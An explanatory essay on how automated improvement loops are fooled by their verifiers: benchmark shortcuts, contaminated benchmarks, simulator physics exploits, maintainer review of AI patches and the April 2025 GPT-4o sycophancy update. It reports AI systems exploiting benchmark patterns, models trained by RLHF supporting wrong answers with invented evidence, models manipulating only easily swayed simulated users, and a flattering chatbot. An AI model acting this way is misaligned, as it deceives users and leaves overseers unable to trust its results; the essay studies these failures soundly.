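A score hidden from the proposer can still become biased if the loop uses it to choose a winner. This was the main objection to the system introduced in *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model reads records of its own failures and proposes small changes to its harness. Typical changes were instructions to create the required output file early or not to repeat a failed command.

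The researchers divided each benchmark's tasks into two groups. The model saw its failures on the "held-in" tasks but nothing from the "held-out" ones. If Δ_in and Δ_ho are the changes in the number of successful attempts in each group, the loop accepts an edit when

Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0, and at least one of them is positive.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks. In all nine combinations, the final harness improved the success rate in both groups. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the held-out success rate rose from 40.5% to 61.9% for one model, from 23.8% to 38.1% for another and from 42.9% to 57.1% for the third.

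An online reviewer of *Self-Harness* pointed out that the held-out scores had helped decide which edits to keep, so they served as validation data and could not also provide an unbiased final result. The reviewer recommended a third group of tasks that neither the model nor the acceptance rule would use. The reviewer also asked for a comparison with a generic checklist written by a person, since the starting harness was minimal and many of the accepted edits were standard advice.

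Consistent improvement is less surprising given that the acceptance rule rejects any edit that lowers either score. The Terminal-Bench percentages imply only 21 held-out tasks with two attempts each, so the rise from 40.5% to 61.9% was nine more successful attempts out of 42. An edit with no effect would have about a one-in-four chance of being accepted if the two scores varied independently and each was as likely to rise as to fall. Still, some of the gains are large. On AppWorld, which tests work across several apps, one model's held-out success rate rose from 41.1% to 77.8% on 90 tasks, and luck in selection is unlikely to explain most of that gain.

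An earlier, related method called AHE showed no average gain when researchers kept the final test separate. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 45 Terminal-Bench tasks to search for better harnesses, 10 to choose the winner and 34 for the final test. Across three models, average success was 63.2% both before and after. The method and models differed from those in the Self-Harness tests, so this doesn't show that the gains from Self-Harness were false. The researchers found large gains on long games when the loop adapted the harness to the same game it was playing. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5. Such a gain is useful for doing well at that game, but it doesn't show that the new harness would help with others.

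### Shortcuts that hidden tests share

Separate test data remove the bias from selection, but they can't reveal a shortcut that works on every part of the benchmark. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, found such a shortcut in LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test. In 21 of the 35 questions used for the search, the right answer was an option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. Whenever such an option appeared, it was right. Three systems for improving harnesses all found the pattern. Two instructed the model to choose that option, and the third added code to detect its wording.

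The same pattern appeared in the final test. One small model's improved harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that had this option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall score of 60% would look like evidence of general mathematical ability to anyone who didn't inspect the questions.

On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the loop replaced the same small model with a 503-line program of fixed rules. The program completed every task in the search set without calling the language model. It was nearly perfect on held-out tasks, including types the researchers had deliberately left out of the search. The researchers suspect that the much stronger model proposing the changes already had knowledge of the benchmark. The program would be a good solution for someone who only wanted to automate these tasks, but its results don't show whether the small model became a better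 agent.

Ding and colleagues estimated how common such gains were by disabling the shortcuts they had found and giving the original agents as much computation as the improved ones. Among 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, benchmark-specific shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The rest may include gains from shortcuts they missed. Choosing the winner on validation data raised the final score in 10 of 16 cases and lowered it in six.

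AIDE² avoids some of these problems by holding every agent in a comparison to the same limits on spending or steps, and by using outside benchmarks for the final comparison. Its gain on the weather task is also hard to attribute to shortcuts in the selection tasks, because the weather task has little in common with them.

### How benchmarks wear out

A good benchmark can lose its value as models improve and its problems spread online. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, runs tests on models' fixes for real problems in software projects. It became a standard measure of coding ability, but in February 2026 OpenAI recommended in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that developers stop relying on it.

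One reason was that models had seen some of the problems during training. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google had memorized some of the original fixes. Their scores on those problems therefore overstate their coding ability.

The other reason was that some tests rejected correct solutions. According to Useful Machines, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because o3 would fail more often on flawed problems.

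These two faults interact as scores rise. Once the best models solve most of the sound problems, the flawed ones make up a larger share of what remains. If a test requires a detail missing from the description, a capable model may fail while a model that has memorized the original fix passes. Small differences between the top models can then depend more on memorization than on skill. These flaws would be real even if OpenAI had a strategic motive, which The Decoder notes is possible because contaminated scores can make competitors look stronger.

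OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It later reported that the best models' success rate on the benchmark's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that rise may reflect better coding, but the score alone doesn't show how much, if any, came from memorization. The high success rate also leaves limited room to measure further progress.

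## Simulators: robot training programs written by language models

Testing a controller on a real robot is slow, and a bad controller can break the machine. Many loops therefore test controllers in a simulator, a program that calculates how the robot and the objects around it would move. A simulator can run much faster than real time, and a simulated fall does no damage. The goal is usually a robot that works in the real world, but a good score shows only that the controller works in the simulator's approximate physics.

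### Eureka's loop, 2023

Engineers often train robot controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries many actions and gradually adopts those that earn more reward. Someone has to write the reward function, a short program that scores the robot from moment to moment. Rewarding only final success often teaches the controller nothing, because it may never succeed by chance. Engineers therefore add smaller rewards, such as one for moving a hand closer to an object, and adjust them by trial and error.

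Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave this job to OpenAI's GPT-4. They supplied a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, and the loop then repeated four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses each one to train a controller in the simulator.
3. A fixed task score, which GPT-4 cannot change, measures how well each controller performs.
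4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, along with a log of how its components and the task score changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

The researchers did five runs of five rounds each per task, for a total of 400 reward functions. Here the candidate is the reward function, and the verifier is the simulated training together with the task score. If a controller exploits a badly written reward function without doing the task, the task score is low and the loop discards that function. The loop has no such protection against errors in the simulator or the task score.

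The researchers tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot, including four-legged walkers and pairs of human-like hands. Its reward functions outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The experts had designed the tasks themselves, and the training settings had been chosen to suit their reward functions. This gave them an advantage, but Eureka had 400 scored attempts. Luck in a single training run probably explains little of Eureka's lead, because the researchers trained five new controllers with each final reward function.

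They also acknowledged that the task score might not match what people want. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and gave GPT-4 written feedback in place of the automatic log. The resulting controller was a bit slower than the one Eureka had optimized for the task score, but most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred the slower one. The researchers thought its gait looked safer and more stable.

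### Why success in simulation can fail on a robot

The simplest cause of failure is a wrong value for a physical parameter in the simulator. A foot slips if it pushes sideways with more than μ times the force pressing it against the ground, where μ is the coefficient of friction. A walking robot on level ground can therefore accelerate at no more than μg, where g is 9.8 m/s². If the simulator sets μ to 1, a controller may learn to accelerate at 8 m/s². On a real floor with μ = 0.5, the limit is 4.9 m/s², so the robot slips. If the real robot is heavier than the simulated one, the same motor commands move it less.

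Simulators can also leave out delays. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels 4 centimeters during a 20-millisecond delay, so a controller trained without that delay would react to a position the robot has already left. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) lists motors, contact between objects, and delays as common sources of difference between simulated and real motion.

Errors in the physics code are more dangerous in a loop because the search can find and exploit them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from researchers who used evolutionary algorithms. In one example from the 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could swim. His simulator advanced time in small steps using Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant during each step. This worked well for ordinary movement, but errors accumulated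 when a body part moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

A simple case shows where such energy comes from. Suppose a body part swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, with position x, velocity v and angular frequency ω. With a time step of h, Euler's method gives

x_new = x + hv

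v_new = v − hω²x

The energy per unit of mass is E = (v² + ω²x²)/2. Substituting the new values gives

E_new = (1 + h²ω²) · E

Real motion without friction would conserve this energy, but the simulated motion gains some at every step. With h = 0.01 seconds, the energy of a swing grows about 4% per second if ω = 2 and about fiftyfold per second if ω = 20. A search that rewards speed will therefore favor fast twitching, much as AlphaEvolve's search favored irregular functions that exploited a numerical approximation.

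Lehman and colleagues describe another simulator that saved computation by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, so the simulator tested them with long, less accurate steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator corrected this by pushing them upward, which made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the ground without walking. The researchers raised the minimum size, added damping where creatures touched the ground, and adjusted the calculation of the time step.

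### DrEureka's real-robot tests, 2024

The next year, most of the same team tried a controller from the original Eureka method on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The robot was supposed to walk forward at 2 m/s along a five-meter track, but it made no forward progress. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a controller can often raise its simulated score by overexerting the motors or moving unnaturally. The loop then favors reward functions that do not penalize such behavior.

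DrEureka made two changes: it asked GPT-4 for reward functions that also encouraged safe, smooth and stable movement, and it varied the simulator's physical settings during training. Varying the settings, called domain randomization, forces a controller to work under many conditions instead of just one.

To find suitable ranges, DrEureka trained a controller with the default settings, then changed one setting at a time and recorded the lowest and highest values at which the controller still succeeded. GPT-4 received these limits for 13 settings, including friction, added mass and motor strength, and selected which to vary and by how much. For example, it selected only small changes in gravity, to represent minor slopes. The researchers repeated this step 16 times, trained controllers with each set of ranges, and tested all of them on the real robot. The table shows the means and standard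 deviations.

| Training method | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m, maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Eureka | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Human-designed reward and ranges | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 ± 1.57 |
| DrEureka reward, no variation | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 ± 1.04 |
| DrEureka reward, full range for every setting | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 ± 0.58 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 sets of ranges | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 ± 0.78 |
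| DrEureka, best of 16 sets of ranges | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |

The average is a fairer comparison with the human design than the best result, which the researchers selected using the same real-world tests. On average, DrEureka's controllers were about 26% faster. The safer reward function seems to have made the largest difference, since the robot trained with it walked at 1.21 m/s even when the simulator's settings weren't varied. Varying them added about 0.45 m/s.

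The limits from the first controller were essential. When GPT-4 chose ranges without them, 15 of the 16 resulting controllers moved so jerkily and dangerously that the researchers scored them as zero. Many triggered the robot's motor protection.

DrEureka also trained a robot hand to rotate a cube for 20 seconds. The human-designed method turned it 3.24 radians on average, or about half a turn, and never dropped it. On average, DrEureka's controllers turned it 4.67 radians but held it for only 16.3 seconds. The best one turned it 9.39 radians, about one and a half turns, without dropping it.

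The controllers had each trained under different conditions, so their scores in the simulator were not comparable, and the researchers had to test them on the real robot to choose the best one. That was practical with 16 sets of ranges, but it would not be with the hundreds of candidates that Eureka's loop produces.

### What variation costs

Let F(c, s) be the score of controller c under physical settings s. Ordinary training looks for the controller with the highest F(c, s₀), where s₀ is the default settings. Domain randomization looks for the controller with the highest average F(c, s) over the chosen range of settings.

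Suppose the range contains three equally likely types of floor. A specialized controller scores 10 on the first type and 2 on each of the others, for an average of 4.7. A cautious controller scores 6 on all three, so training selects it. If the robot will walk only on the first type, training has falsely rejected the better controller. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* concludes that such caution helps when the real conditions are unknown and failure would have serious consequences, but otherwise reduces performance needlessly.

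*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared narrow, medium and wide ranges of variation for a humanoid robot. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 with medium and 0.27 with wide. The researchers had tuned the medium ranges for this trade-off, so the best width may differ for another robot. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends first measuring the real robot's most important properties, then varying the settings only enough to cover the remaining uncertainty. This loses less precision than using wide ranges for everything.

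Varying a simulator's settings also cannot directly represent an effect that the simulator omits. For instance, none of DrEureka's 13 settings was a delay in sensing or control, so GPT-4 could not specify training with different delays. Varying friction or mass would not have corrected the energy error that Sims's swimmers exploited.

A controller can sometimes cope with an effect missing from its simulator. Ma and colleagues trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, although their simulator could not accurately model a soft, bouncy ball. The robot stayed on a real ball for an average of 15.4 seconds in the lab, compared with 10.7 seconds in simulation. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it stayed on for more than four minutes. The longer time in the lab does not show that the real task was easier, because the simulated tests included a wide range of disturbances and a strap supported the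 real robot in case it fell.

### Simulators learned from video

A learned simulator predicts future video or sensor readings from recorded examples, instead of calculating motion from equations written by people. This can make cloth, liquids and other hard-to-model materials easier to represent. But the simulator may also predict something that looks realistic but is physically impossible.

Google DeepMind tested this approach with its video-generating model, Veo, in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Veo further on robot recordings so that it could predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after a given movement. The robot's controller used the predicted images to choose its next movement, and this cycle repeated for eight seconds. People then judged from the video whether the robot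 had succeeded.

The researchers compared eight controllers on 80 combinations of scenes and instructions. The full study used more than 1,600 trials on real robots. Veo ranked the controllers accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low. Veo also had trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

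The team also edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects, distractions or backgrounds. For the strongest controller, Veo correctly predicted that handling an unfamiliar object would reduce success the most. The simulations also revealed dangerous behavior. In one, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and in another it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. The team reproduced both behaviors with real props.

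### Correct rankings and correct success rates

Suppose three controllers actually succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, and a simulator predicts 50%, 35% and 20%. The predictions rank the controllers correctly and correlate perfectly with the actual rates, but they are all far too low. A loop that only has to pick the best controller would still choose correctly, but the predictions would mislead someone deciding whether a controller is reliable enough to use.

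In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), by contrast, two learned simulators tended to make tasks look easier than they were on real robots. This makes a false acceptance more likely if the loop keeps any controller whose predicted success rate exceeds a fixed threshold.

A bias that varies between controllers can change the ranking too. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared two learned simulators with a conventional physics simulator, using eight controllers. One learned simulator underestimated the three best controllers by 12 to 18 percentage points and ranked several in the wrong order. The other, PrimeSim, ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points. Saving computation can also cause ranking errors. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that some video models reversed the real order of two controllers when they generated each prediction in only two steps.

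### When controllers train inside the learned simulator

The Veo study tested controllers that had not been optimized against Veo. In an improvement loop, however, training favors whatever behavior the simulator scores too highly. *WoVR* (2026) describes how small errors can accumulate over a long simulated video until it shows a success that would not have happened, and training then rewards the actions that led to it. The method reduces this problem by starting some simulations close to the important moments, so fewer errors build up beforehand.

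A short period of training can still produce real gains. After 200 training steps inside PrimeSim, a controller's success rate in the physics simulator rose from 61.7% to 73.2%. PrimeSim's own estimate remained accurate, rising from 60.1% to 71.9%. But the test covered only one controller and used another simulator as the reference. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports results from a real two-armed robot. After training in a learned simulator with improved physics, the robot's average success rate on four tasks was 20 percentage points higher than before training, and 12 points higher than after training in the unimproved simulator.

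Longer training in a simulator can make its score misleading. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on 30 hours of a robot handling objects without supervision. Its predicted success rates for 18 fixed controllers correlated at 0.88 with the real ones, and training inside it improved real success rates by up to 65%. But with prolonged training, controllers could keep improving in the simulator while getting worse on the real robot. The researchers suggest using real trials to decide when to stop.

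*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) helps explain why a good ranking of a few controllers gives no guarantee about others. Let J(c) be a controller's expected reward in reality and Ĵ(c) its expected reward in the simulator. The paper calls the simulator exploitable if there are two controllers, a and b, for which

J(a) > J(b) but Ĵ(b) > Ĵ(a)

It proves that such a pair is almost unavoidable when the set of possible controllers is large, unless the simulator ranks all of them exactly as reality does or gives them all the same score. The proof does not show how large the error is or whether training will find it. A correct ranking of eight fixed controllers is therefore good evidence about similar ones, but much weaker evidence about a controller trained for a long time in the simulator. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) recommends testing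 both cases separately.

The system that judges success in the video can also be exploited. *CriticHack* (2026) trained a controller to open a drawer, using a model that scored camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 points, but the controller also became more likely to act on the wrong object, which the success rate alone would not have revealed.

Developers can repair a learned simulator by trying an exploit on a real robot and retraining the simulator on the results. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a simulated humanoid learned to move its hand into a lifting pose that made a box teleport into its grasp. The researchers ran the same controller on the real robot, recorded what happened, and retrained the simulator on the recordings. In the updated simulator, the box no longer jumped into the robot's hand.

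## Human review: maintainers judging AI-written code

Passing the tests is rarely enough to get a change into a software project. A maintainer, one of the developers responsible for the project, reads the change (called a patch or pull request) and decides whether to merge it into the main code. Maintainers notice problems that tests miss, and their approval is close to the intended goal because they have to maintain the code they merge. But they are slow and inconsistent, and a wrong patch can look convincing to them.

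### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainer

METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI had stopped recommending a month earlier. The maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason.

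METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch. It asked them to review as they normally would, but without automated checks. They also had to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the models to write any.

The maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after a correction for their own inconsistency. To make that correction, METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. The corrected merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' test scores on all the issues. Without the correction, the difference was 35 points.

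Dividing by 0.68 gives the right answer only if maintainers never accept a bad patch. With p (the share of good patches), s and f as in the precision formula, the share that maintainers accept is m = p·s + (1 − p)·f, which gives

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

With m = 0.34 and s = 0.68, the corrected rate p is 50% if f is zero but 41% if f is 0.1. The correction therefore overstates the models' rate if maintainers sometimes accept bad patches. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval is about 55% to 81%, so the corrected rate in this example could be between 42% and 62%.

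Much of the maintainers' inconsistency was about finishing touches. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable. But finishing touches don't explain the AI patches' lower results. When METR counted every patch that was more than 80% of the way there as a success, the models still scored only about half as high as they had on the tests.

The gap between test scores and merge rates ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it's unclear whether the larger gap reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's.

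The maintainers also reviewed the 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue. This suggests few false rejections, but the sample was small and not random. According to OpenAI, such errors occur because developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, and those tests can be too strict for a different solution that also works.

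These results don't establish a limit on what the models could do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a patch after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

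### What a reviewer notices

Some of the rejected patches had bugs that the tests missed, so they failed to solve the problem or broke something else in the project. Others worked but were verbose, ignored the project's conventions, or were otherwise poorly written. As the Claude models improved, more of their failures were of this second kind. Claude Opus 4 had only a slightly higher merge rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its patches passed the tests and were rejected only for code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

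Poor quality matters because other people will later change the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ project. The task was to create one function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, so a test of its output can't detect the difference. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there.

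Reviewers also consider a patch's scope and its fit with the rest of the project. A patch can fix the bug and pass every test while rewriting unrelated files, which gives maintainers more code to check and creates more places for new bugs. Fit is harder to define, but it includes reusing existing functions instead of writing near-copies, since a bug in duplicated code needs fixing in several places.

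### FrontierCode's attempt to grade mergeability

FrontierCode is a benchmark that tries to turn maintainers' judgment into criteria a computer can apply. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are short, so the agent has to use the existing code to work out much of what the maintainer wants.

Lu and colleagues describe several kinds of check:

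| What a maintainer wants to know | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | It runs tests, which a language model can adapt to the names and wording the agent chose |
| Does it break anything or violate the formatting rules? | It runs the project's build and style commands |
| Do the agent's own tests detect the problem? | It runs them on the original code, where they should fail |
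| Does the change stay within the task? | It limits which files and how many lines can change, sometimes with a model's help |
| Is the code well written and consistent with the project? | A language model reviews it against written instructions |

The maintainer labels each criterion as a blocker, meaning that failing it is reason enough to refuse the patch, or as a lesser sign of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

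Task writers also try to break their own criteria. Each one writes a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and tries to get it accepted, then writes an unusual but valid solution to see whether the criteria reject it. The company reports that this work reduced errors, but it describes the reduction differently in two passages, first as an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro and then as 81% fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks.

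Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps most of this method but has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more emphasis on requirements that the instructions imply but don't state. For example, if the instructions mention a bug that also exists in a related part of the code, the agent should fix it in both places. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and Kimi K3 scored 17.7%, down from 44.2%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest of the models compared in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

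This score differs from the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. A solution scores zero if it fails a blocker and at most 100% otherwise, so a score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of attempts cleared every blocker. The share that cleared them may be considerably higher if many of those attempts lost points for quality.

Extra blockers can lower scores even when the underlying work is no harder. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each blocker would meet all ten of ten blockers 60% of the time, but all fourteen of fourteen only 49%. This may explain part of the drop from version 1.1.

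The criteria record maintainers' judgment so it can be used to grade any number of solutions, but they include only what the maintainers thought to write down. A blind review like METR's would show how well the scores predict maintainers' real decisions.

While building the benchmark, Cognition also found mistakes that human reviewers had missed. It started from changes that projects had already merged and often found that these changes handled subtle cases wrongly. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the original change. One automated audit found a security vulnerability in code that a project had accepted.

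### Two committees, the same papers

Experts can disagree about a candidate even when none of them overlooks anything. The organizers of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, measured this in 2021 by sending 10% of submissions to two independent committees. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of the papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*).

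The committees' agreement looks fairly good partly because most submissions were rejected. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, so two committees deciding at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%. The second committee accepted about half of the papers that the first had accepted and roughly 15% of those it had rejected. The decisions therefore reflected real differences between papers, but one committee's acceptance was weak evidence that another would accept the same paper.

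The researchers also concluded that accepting fewer papers would make the process more arbitrary. A loop could have a similar problem late in a run, when the remaining candidates differ only slightly and the choice may depend on the reviewer's mood or taste. Combining several reviewers' votes reduces this kind of error. It does much less about errors the reviewers share, which a proposer trained on human approval can learn to trigger.

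### Learning to convince the reviewer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. Usually a second model, trained to predict those ratings, supplies the reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer to a programming problem or a question about a long passage was correct.

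After the models were trained, people approved more of their answers, but the models had not become better at the tasks. The false acceptance rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the trained model was better at supporting wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones more often passed the simple tests reviewers tried.

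If reviewers accept 90% of correct programs and 30% of incorrect ones, their approval triples the odds that a program is correct. If training raises the share of incorrect programs they accept to 48%, their approval multiplies those odds by only about 1.9.

The study used much weaker models than today's, and reviewers with more time might have caught more errors. Nobody had instructed the models to deceive. A method for detecting deliberately planted deception also missed these misleading answers, perhaps because training had produced them in a different way.

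*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) later found that the same incentive can produce more selective behavior. Models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to identify and manipulate the users who were easy to manipulate, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the rest. A check on a small random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training can produce this behavior, but not how often it happens with real people.

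### More code than people can read

Karpathy's loop tries about a hundred changes in a night, and a person spending 15 minutes on each would need about 25 hours to review them. Automated tests can remove the obvious failures first, but someone still has to read the changes that pass.

Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 firms, which found that coding agents significantly increased the amount of code developers wrote but not the amount of software the firms shipped. WinFuture's *Programmier-KI produziert zwar mehr Code, aber nicht mehr Software* (2026) attributes the study to researchers at Harvard. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, from the French site Developpez.com, reports that review times rose by 49% and requests for revisions nearly doubled, which canceled out the time saved in writing the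 code. The longer review times could reflect patches waiting in a queue as well as reviewers spending longer on each one. The additional requests for revisions suggest that the code also needed more correction.

Google DeepMind also describes people as part of the process. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research but has not significantly accelerated the research overall. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article on the news site Decrypt (October 2026), reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

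That figure measures how often people were involved, not how much they did or whether it helped. A developer who gives an agent one instruction and another who rewrites half of its code could both count as involved. Steering an agent before it writes a patch is also different from checking the patch afterward. The 88% therefore doesn't show how carefully people reviewed the changes, how many errors they caught, or whether the other 12% were correct.

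When a team can't read every accepted candidate, it can review a random sample to estimate how many are bad. Even if a reviewer checks 30 and finds no faults, the true share of bad candidates could still be as high as about 10% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). If the reviewer checks 300 and finds none, that limit falls to about 1%. Sampling can show whether the verifier needs work, but it doesn't identify the bad candidates outside the sample.

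### Help from AI reviewers

A tool that points to specific faults could save reviewers much of this work if, as Leike argues, people can confirm a bug more easily than they can find one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested this idea at OpenAI by training a language model to write critiques of code. The model caught more bugs than OpenAI's paid code reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms.

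False alarms are a particular problem when real faults are rare. In a program with 1,000 functions, ten of them faulty, a tool that flags 80% of faulty functions and 5% of sound ones will find eight faults and raise about 50 false alarms. Checking about 58 functions is far less work than checking 1,000, so the tool is still useful. But a reviewer who reads only the flagged functions will miss the other two faults, and one who grows tired of false alarms may dismiss some of the eight.

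Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment in which 29 experts reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review as a starting point. The experts judged most of the issues the AI raised to be valid. Those who had the AI review tended to concentrate on the places it mentioned instead of searching elsewhere, and they found more minor problems but no more serious ones. They didn't save time or feel more confident in their reviews.

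The tools have improved since that experiment and would presumably point to more of the serious problems now. Reviewers could still rely on them too much, because a reviewer who trusts a tool has less reason to look for what it missed. If the tool uses the same model that wrote the code, it may also overlook that model's mistakes.

How a tool presents its findings also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind gave people different kinds of AI help with fact-checking. When the assistant showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and evidence, they were better at judging when to trust it. For code, the nearest equivalent to that evidence is an input that makes the program fail, because the reviewer can run it and see whether the tool is right.

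## User outcomes: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can also judge a change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the current version or the new one and compares how the two groups respond. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be luck is good evidence that the change caused it. The method is attractive for a propose-and-keep loop because the people the product is for judge each change. But a company can compare only what it records, usually ratings, clicks and return visits. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that had done well in an A/B test. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people.

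### A good test result and an uneasy team

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two postmortems, explains how the company built such updates. Staff tested many small changes to training separately, then combined them into one model. Several reward signals scored the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training made the model more likely to give highly rated answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and newer data.

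The new model did well on OpenAI's fixed test questions in areas such as math, coding and chat. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that engineers had made many versions and tried the best few on users. In the A/B test, people preferred the answers of a version that employees called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. This result was not fully independent of the training. If training had taught the model to earn a thumbs-up, a test that counted thumbs-up and similar reactions would tend to favor it whether or not its answers were better.

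Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. According to OpenAI, the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written guidelines for its models discouraged it. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than a few people's impressions and released the update.

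OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained that the model's praise was absurd. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

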